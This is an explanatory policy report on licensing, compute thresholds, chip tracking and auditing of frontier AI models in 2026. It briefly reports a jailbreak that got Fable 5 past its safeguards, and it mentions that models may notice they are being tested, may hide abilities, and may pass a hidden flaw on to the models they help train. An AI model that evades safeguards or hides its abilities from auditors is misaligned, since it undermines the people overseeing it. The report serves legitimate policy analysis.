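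A long review is also less practical for an AI model than for a reactor design, which stays in use for decades. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. A year-long review of GPT-5.6 would have ended long after customers had switched to newer models.

The older regimes also approve something fairly specific. The FDA approves a drug for a stated disease and dose, and the nuclear commission licenses a reactor design at a particular site. A general-purpose model has no list of uses, and its risks depend partly on the tools that customers connect to it.

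Staged drug trials look easier to copy, since a developer can give a model to a few organisations before everyone else, but an uneventful preview reveals little about misuse. A phase 1 volunteer's liver reacts to a drug much as a later patient's will, whereas trusted companies use a model differently from criminals. Testers therefore have to imitate the criminals.

On this evidence, no developer can yet prove that a model is generally safe, as a drug-style licence would require. A narrower, more realistic licence would require good security against theft and a few weeks of testing for specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

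### What the United States does now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model whose only dangerous capabilities are in biology could fall outside the scheme.

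A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order disclaims compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing by executive order anyway, without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Ten days after the signing, government restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two new models. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off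 for everyone. Anthropic's account confirms the trade-site report about the export controls.

Anthropic later tested older and weaker models and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. The company had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and the government disclosed no specific threat. Quartz reported that, by Anthropic's account, the US government had helped to test the models before launch. That pre-release review did not prevent the jailbreak or the shutdown.

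The controls ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised to coordinate with the government on future models.

Officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners they had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. About 20 companies got the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for wide release. A White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

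OpenAI itself slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first and that paying customers were due to follow within days.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

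Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June. The White House official was right about the law, but the critics seem right that the scheme isn't voluntary in practice, because no developer that watched Fable 5 disappear would treat a request from the same government as optional.

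Even so, it is a poor example of licensing, because an applicant for a drug or reactor licence knows the criteria, gets written reasons and can appeal. The Atlantic Council article proposes similar safeguards for AI restrictions: public criteria, a written finding from CAISI before the Commerce Department acts, notice to Congress within 48 hours and expiry after 30 days. It also warns that developers may stop volunteering information if it can get a model banned.

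The MONITOR Act would turn the request into a legal duty to get the new regulator's approval. If that duty applied only at release, training and internal use would still depend on other rules.

### Is the delay worth it?

The main argument for licensing is that some harms, such as a pandemic, can't be undone or compensated for afterwards. Licensing also shifts the work of investigating dangers to the developer, which might otherwise prefer not to know about them. Drug companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell drugs without them, and an AI developer that needed permission would have a similar reason to investigate.

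But waiting for permission also delays a model's benefits. OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that restricted access keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks. Early access for trusted partners addresses part of this complaint, but a small hospital is unlikely to be among them.

A review is worth having when *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *r* is the amount by which the review lowers the probability of a disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would do and *C* is the cost of the delay. Suppose a month's delay costs society $3 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The review then has to lower the probability by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the tests can't detect the danger, *r* is close to zero and the delay brings almost no benefit. The case for licensing therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are, not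 only on how large the harm could be.

Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate. A company that spends billions on AI can easily afford a $20 million application, but the expense could put a small one out of business. A high compute threshold mostly avoids this problem, since anyone able to train a model above it is already rich. It is harder to justify giving large companies an advantage by keeping a review framework secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies have read the White House framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

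Foreign competition is a more difficult objection. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese rivals win. The United States can require a licence from any company that sells there, just as it requires foreign drug companies to get FDA approval. But a Chinese company could still sell in Brazil while an American one waits for its licence. A 30-day review would probably reduce the American lead only slightly, but a year-long one could eliminate it.

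### Open-weight models

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Researchers can study such a model closely, a hospital can run it without sending records to an outside company, and small firms depend less on a few large sellers.

Licensing could amount to a ban on open-weight models. A typical licence might require the developer to watch for misuse and repair flaws after release, as Smith suggests, and nobody can do that for copies on other people's computers. Users can also remove the safeguards with a little extra training. Requiring a licence for every altered copy would be unenforceable, but if altered copies were exempt, approval of the original would mean little.

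The best argument for checking a model before release is that nobody can recall its weights once they are published. A regulator could test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and assess how much more harm it could enable than the models people can already download. Most open models would pass this test easily.

Foreign open-weight models limit what licensing can achieve. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that could reproduce the Fable 5 attack demonstration. Once a foreign developer publishes a model with a dangerous ability, an American licence can no longer keep that ability from criminals. Licensing can only delay their access, perhaps by several months, and the delay is valuable only if defenders use it to repair software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders.

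### Free speech

American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, in which the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still considers limits on releasing open models, or on selling access to a model, a form of prior restraint.

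The closest precedent is a 1999 case in which a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code as a prior restraint on speech. The full court cancelled that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the case did not settle whether such licensing is constitutional.

A licensing scheme can be constitutional even if it imposes a prior restraint on speech. In the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed licensing if the censor decided quickly, went promptly to court and carried the burden of proof. If judges applied that test to AI models, a 30-day review might survive, but a drug-style rule that made the developer prove safety probably wouldn't. Judges might instead treat a model's ability to break into computers as conduct, which the state can license more freely.

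The James Madison Institute worries that an administration could censor a model informally, by using its power over the launch to extract concessions about what the model may express. Published criteria limited to specified dangers would make such demands harder to disguise, and a developer could ask a court to reject them.

### A wait before the next model

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a wait at a different point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* suggests that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Without this wait, if Heron had a hidden flaw and also wrote the code that trains its successor, the flaw could spread before anyone found it.

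How much a wait for permission slows progress depends on how much work can continue in the meantime. If a generation of models takes 180 days and all work stops for a wait of 60 to 90 days, the cycle grows to between 240 and 270 days, and progress slows by a quarter to a third. The real slowdown would be smaller because engineers could keep working with the older model.

Under a waiting period, unlike a licence, a developer can go ahead once the time is up without anyone's approval. The wait would achieve little unless testers used the time to look for problems and somebody could extend the wait or stop the work if they found one. Amodei also wants outside testing and a government power to block risky training, which would meet both conditions.

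The law would have to define "much stronger". A developer could avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps, none large enough to count, unless the law compared each version with the last one testers examined. Somebody would also have to notice when internal use began, which is one job for the evaluators Amodei wants inside the laboratories.

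## How could anyone know who is building a powerful model?

A licence or a waiting period works only if the authority knows that somebody is training a model. In the earlier example, Illinois knows about Larkfield because the company filled in a form. If Larkfield hadn't done so, officials would have had to look for outward signs of training, the best of which is the computing power it uses.

Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of a powerful model. People can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace, and the researchers fit into an ordinary office. But a frontier developer also needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. CSIS reports in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. Rahman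 (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the largest data centres, where such chips run, use too much power and cover too much ground to escape detection by satellites and monitoring of the electricity grid.

### How much computation a model takes

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. For a *dense* model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the standard formula is:

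training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short chunks of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

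6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 4% below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training on another two trillion tokens would put the model over the American one too. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these models only that fraction goes into the formula.

The same arithmetic gives the size of the data centre. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what developers get from Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the company needs about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, so the number needed falls with each generation.

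### Where lawmakers draw the line

| Rule | Status | Training compute | Money tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | In force | 10²⁵ | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
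| FRONTIER Act (July text), basic tier | Proposed | 10²⁶ | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Proposed | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Proposed | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

Rahman cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. If those estimates are right, both models are above the EU line but below the American one, although each was among the most capable in the world when OpenAI released it.

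Financial thresholds keep heavy duties away from small companies, but revenue alone is a poor guide to whether a developer is building a powerful model. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train frontier models for years before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, criticizes an earlier draft that would have exempted such a laboratory entirely. In the July text, the basic duties begin on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

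The July text only partly closes the gap, because its two upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the basic tier and would not have to publish a safety framework. Requiring either revenue or spending would fix this. The U.S. House of Representatives text does add in the money of affiliated companies, so a developer can't get under the thresholds by splitting itself up, and it counts AI spending regardless of how accountants record it.

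### Why a compute line wears out

Suppose better training methods cut the computation that a given ability requires by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. A fixed threshold would still cover the leading developers, whose models keep growing, but would miss developers who reach the same ability two years later. Cheaper chips would also bring more companies over the threshold with models that were no longer unusual. A regulator might therefore want to raise the threshold to exclude those models, but also to lower it to include smaller models with dangerous abilities.

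*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the line further. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a smaller model trained this way can keep much of the stronger model's performance without repeating the original training run. The July FRONTIER text counts the original run and any later modification of an earlier model, but it is unclear whether training a new model on Heron's answers would count as modifying Heron. If it wouldn't, the new model's total would leave out most of the computation behind its abilities.

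In *reinforcement learning*, the developer gives a model tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. The formula above doesn't fit this stage because much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. The July text includes this computation in the total, but a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot, so two models with almost the same total could differ greatly in what they can do.

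A model can do more when its user uses more computation on each question, by letting it reason for an hour instead of a minute or by running many copies at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every regime it compared sets its threshold by training compute, and that none imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. A regulator who tests a model with little computation may also underestimate what a customer using much more could get from it.

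Compute thresholds still have some use, but they are better for identifying companies than for measuring danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

One alternative is to define covered models by what they can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act takes this approach and also covers systems that combine several models, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. President Trump's June order also defines them by capability, using a classified test of hacking ability. A capability test measures something closer to the danger, but somebody has to run it before anyone knows whether the law applies. A developer that never tests its model, or tests it badly, might sincerely believe it was exempt.

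Lawmakers could instead regulate any developer that spends more than $1 billion on AI. The rules would then cover all its models, including small, efficient and distilled ones. This would miss a small team that cheaply adapts an existing model for dangerous biology. The lower biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 was better suited to that case.

Combining these tests is probably the most workable arrangement. Officials can measure spending and planned computation before a model exists, so those measures could determine which developers have to run capability tests. The results could then determine what else each developer must do.

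### Four ways to find the developers

A threshold is useful only if officials can tell who has crossed it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates three things to check about a chip: where it is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. No method in use today reveals all three.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist? |
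|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | Companies that obey the law | Companies that hide or lie | Yes, in the EU; New York's register opens in January 2027 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large numbers of chips | Developers that own their chips; customers behind front companies | A US rule proposed in 2024 stalled |
| Chip registry and location checks | Who owns a chip and roughly where it is | Who uses it remotely, and for what | Optional software from Nvidia; compulsory checks are only proposals |
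| Hardware attestation | What software a chip is running | Older chips, and usually the purpose of the work | In part; proof of a whole training run is still research |

Reports work fairly well for big companies, which have investors, suppliers and thousands of employees who could expose a lie. They don't help with a developer that hides, or one in a country whose government doesn't ask for them. Officials can compare reports with satellite images and electricity use, but a data centre that trains models looks much the same from above as one that runs them for customers. Rahman also concludes that a well-funded developer could avoid using a large site by spreading the work over many small ones. Recommended countermeasures include whistleblowing, forensic accounting and rules that require clusters of chips to be registered based on memory as well as speed.

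Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which could check customers' identities as banks do and tell the government when someone orders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers wouldn't need to read the customer's data, because an order for 29,000 chips for 100 days would stand out. But if the customer split that order evenly among six providers, each would see fewer than 5,000 chips, so a central office would have to add up the reports. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on those training large models, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

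Cloud checks are the only one of the four methods aimed directly at remote users. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports in December that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not flag this use, because the chips are where they are supposed to be.

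A chip registry would record each chip's owner and intended location, like a land register. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters notify the Commerce Department of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. To check the register, officials need to find the chips, and timing a message is a fairly cheap way to do it:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
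2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes six milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby as long as the key stays secret.

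IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system for checking where chips are would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but not trivial, and warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. A chip might reply late only because of a bad connection, or fail to reply because it is broken. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several sales.

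The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November as part of the annual defence bill, would require some form of checking for exported chips. The Commerce Department could choose among location signals, inspections and statements from companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that it could meet them. Nvidia already offers customers software that can indicate which country their chips are in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, notes that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. It complains that opponents want proof at global scale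 while resisting the deployment that could provide it.

The most ambitious method is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its own work. Some Nvidia chips can already attest which software they have loaded and whether it is running in a protected mode. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the company's location software uses the same security feature. This doesn't show that a chip is part of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Researchers have proposed chips that also save occasional fingerprints of the model during training. Inspectors would later use the developer's record of the run to repeat small parts of it and check whether the fingerprints matched. This could eventually show what the chips were used for, but replacing the millions already in use would take years.

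### What happened to Nvidia's chips

American export controls have tested supply-chain tracking in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, giving both officials and sellers reason to track the shipments. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted for the first time that smugglers had got the company's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

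Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) found that Nvidia had approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports by 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Huang testified to learning in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

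Another case suggests that visiting a data centre isn't always enough. In March, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting at least $2.5 billion of AI equipment to China (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). The indictment alleges that the 2,107 servers Super Micro's own compliance team recorded in August 2025 were non-working dummies, and that the real ones had already gone to China (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*). It also alleges that in December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. The broker has pleaded guilty, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

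If each of those servers held eight chips, as is common, they contained about 17,000 chips, more than half the number needed for the 10²⁶ run above. A paper registry would not have revealed the diversion, because the stickers would have matched the records. A signed location check would probably have exposed it, because a dummy has no working chip to sign a reply. The smugglers could have kept the real chips offline, but 17,000 chips failing to respond would have been a good reason to send an inspector.

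Shipping documents were not much help either. In another prosecution, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked valid when the goods left the United States, and exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. That exception may be a weak point. ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), summarising an investigation by CBS News, reports that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States leased or resold their chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

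Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months and only the chips that appear in public records. These cases are strong evidence against relying on paperwork and announced visits abroad, but weaker evidence about how a domestic registry would perform. The smugglers were supplying a country where American inspectors have little access, whereas a regulator in Illinois could get a court order and inspect the building.

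### How nuclear inspectors keep count

The best-developed system for tracking dangerous technology belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A country declares its material and the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts, and after every stocktaking the inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

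Inspectors weigh and sample the nuclear material, seal containers and review footage from their own cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sells 500, it should have 11,500, and any shortfall is the number missing. Plutonium in a processing plant is partly in pipes and tanks, so no one can measure it exactly. At a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

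But accounts cover only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement, which most countries have since accepted. It lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take swabs for traces of undeclared work. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the American bill provides only for "periodic" inspections of chips, which could give smugglers time to prepare. The dummy servers make this a serious criticism. Congress could address it by making some inspections random.

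Chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip that trained a dangerous model looks the same as one used for harmless work. A bomb uses up its plutonium, while a finished model can be copied endlessly and needs far fewer chips to run than to train. If someone copies the weights before inspectors arrive, finding every chip won't get the model back. And unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds a year as software improves.

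The IAEA also depends on a bargain that has no equivalent for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar incentive, making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part in regulation. This would work best while those chips are scarce and come mainly from one group of allies. China is building its own chip industry, partly because of American export controls, so the offer may become less attractive over time.

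### Who else would be watching?

A system that finds illicit developers could also help a government keep watch on lawful ones. The methods differ a lot in how much they reveal. A location signal shows roughly where a chip is, but not the data on it. A cloud provider's report links a named customer to a large amount of computing. Attestation of a chip's workload could expose a company's research methods or a hospital's use of patient records, unless the system's designers carefully limited what information was shared outside the facility.

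Foreign buyers also worry about who controls the chips. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a means of remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). An American law that required tracking would make such suspicions partly true and could send customers to other suppliers.

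A law could allow chip tracking without allowing shutdown, though. The Chip Security Act is mainly about finding chips. Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. Whoever controlled those licences could shut down a foreign hospital's computers, and so could a hacker who broke into the system.

Surveillance also tends to expand once it exists. Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, asks the Energy Department to propose "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing, but sets no minimum size for the users to be monitored. CSET would have an independent organisation run the location servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. This could also protect privacy if the organisation told the government only about chips in the wrong place.

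The strength of the privacy objection depends mostly on the threshold. A rule that starts at 29,000 chips affects a few very large companies, and the public interest in knowing what they are doing easily outweighs their privacy. Rahman describes an international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues that would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including those at many university laboratories and small firms. As training becomes more efficient, a government that relied on tracking chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, and so monitor many more people, or miss more of the dangerous models.

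## What can an audit of an AI developer find out?

Tracking a company's chips can reveal that it is training a powerful model, but not whether the model is dangerous or whether the company is careful with it. An auditor has to look inside the company to find that out.

### Three jobs called auditing

People use the word "audit" for three quite different jobs:

- a *compliance audit* checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework;
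- an *adequacy review* judges whether following the framework would actually keep the risk low;
- a *model evaluation* tests the model itself.

A company can do well on compliance and badly on adequacy. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises not to release Heron if the model scores more than 80% on 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Heron scores 74%, and the compliance auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and got the right signature before release, so Larkfield passes.

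A biologist reviewing the framework would be much less satisfied. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model can coach a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, and Larkfield never explained why it chose 80%. Testers who spent a month with Heron might find that it coaches beginners rather well, which would show that the promise Larkfield kept was too weak to protect anyone.

The yearly audit in Illinois is mainly a compliance audit. Whether a framework is adequate is harder to audit because there is little agreement on what a good one contains. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found no criteria for frontier AI that were both detailed and universally accepted. An auditor could borrow criteria from the law, but on their reading the California and New York laws leave out some harms entirely, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

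### From scope to publication

Brundage and colleagues propose a standard procedure, which draws on financial auditing. At Larkfield it might go like this:

1. *Scope.* The auditor and the company agree which risks and systems the audit will cover. They write down what it leaves out and why.
2. *Criteria.* The auditor decides what would count as passing before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit them.
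3. *Access.* Larkfield gives the auditor accounts on its systems, hands over documents and makes staff available for interviews. A contract settles who may see what and how they must protect it.
4. *Evidence.* The auditor repeats some of Larkfield's tests, adds private ones, compares release records with the rules, and checks that the version of Heron under test is the one customers use.
5. *Findings.* The auditor drafts conclusions, with reasons and a level of confidence. If Larkfield refused access without a good reason, the auditor counts that against the company.
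6. *Corrections.* Larkfield can point out factual errors, reply to criticism and fix problems before publication. The auditor keeps a record of the replies.
7. *Publication.* Larkfield's board gets the full report, and a regulator may get it too. The public gets a version without trade secrets or details that would help attackers.

The corrections stage is useful but risky, because a company can use it to press for a more favorable verdict. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dealt with this openly by publishing two reviews of one of Anthropic's risk reports. The original review covered the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. An appendix explains the differences, and METR recommends the original review to readers.

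A badly chosen scope can make even an accurate audit misleading. An auditor might clear the public version of Heron and miss an internal version with wider permissions. Larkfield might connect Heron to a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still carry out the same task in small steps as part of a larger program. Larkfield might also protect its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. For these reasons, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

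### What each kind of access shows

| What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | What the model does for a determined user | Whether it refuses because it can't help or because a safeguard stopped it |
| A version without safeguards | Roughly how much harm the model could enable if the safeguards failed | How often the safeguards fail in practice |
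| The model's written reasoning | Some of the steps behind an answer, such as a remark that the task looks like a test | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities | What the company does with the model |
| Documents and logs | Whether tests and approvals happened as the company described | Anything that nobody recorded |
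| Staff | How people make decisions in practice, including under deadline pressure | What staff don't know or won't admit |

Suppose an AI model refuses all 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen. An auditor who sees only outputs learns that the safeguards withstood those requests. By testing a version without safeguards, the auditor can find out whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. If it seems not to, an auditor with access to the weights can check further by training the model briefly on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. These tests don't show whether the developer's managers would delay a launch because of a bad result, so the auditor also needs to read the minutes of the release meeting and talk privately with the people who attended.

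Companies have good reason to worry about giving auditors deep access, because a leak could give a rival their methods or a foreign government their weights. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, using computers that the company monitors, or dividing the secrets among separate teams. Brundage and colleagues also describe trials in which Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used protected hardware to let each side keep its material private. So far the trials have covered only small systems that no customer uses.

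The auditor also keeps its test questions secret. If Larkfield could see them, it might train Heron on them, and the next score would mean very little.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal so far for such audits. Its 48 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that already test models for developers. Some authors would therefore gain work if governments and companies took their advice, but few other people know as much about the practical difficulties.

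They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and concentrate on those whose developers keep the weights private. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as addiction. Each audit would state one of four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Time | Main access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
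|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and reasoning from several versions; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, safety arguments, staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
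| 3, high | Several years | All models, data and relevant staff; power to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

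The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the parts it examined are typical and that nobody is trying to deceive it. Only the upper two levels are designed to catch a company that lies. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and the authors think it might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

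In January 2026 the authors considered level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

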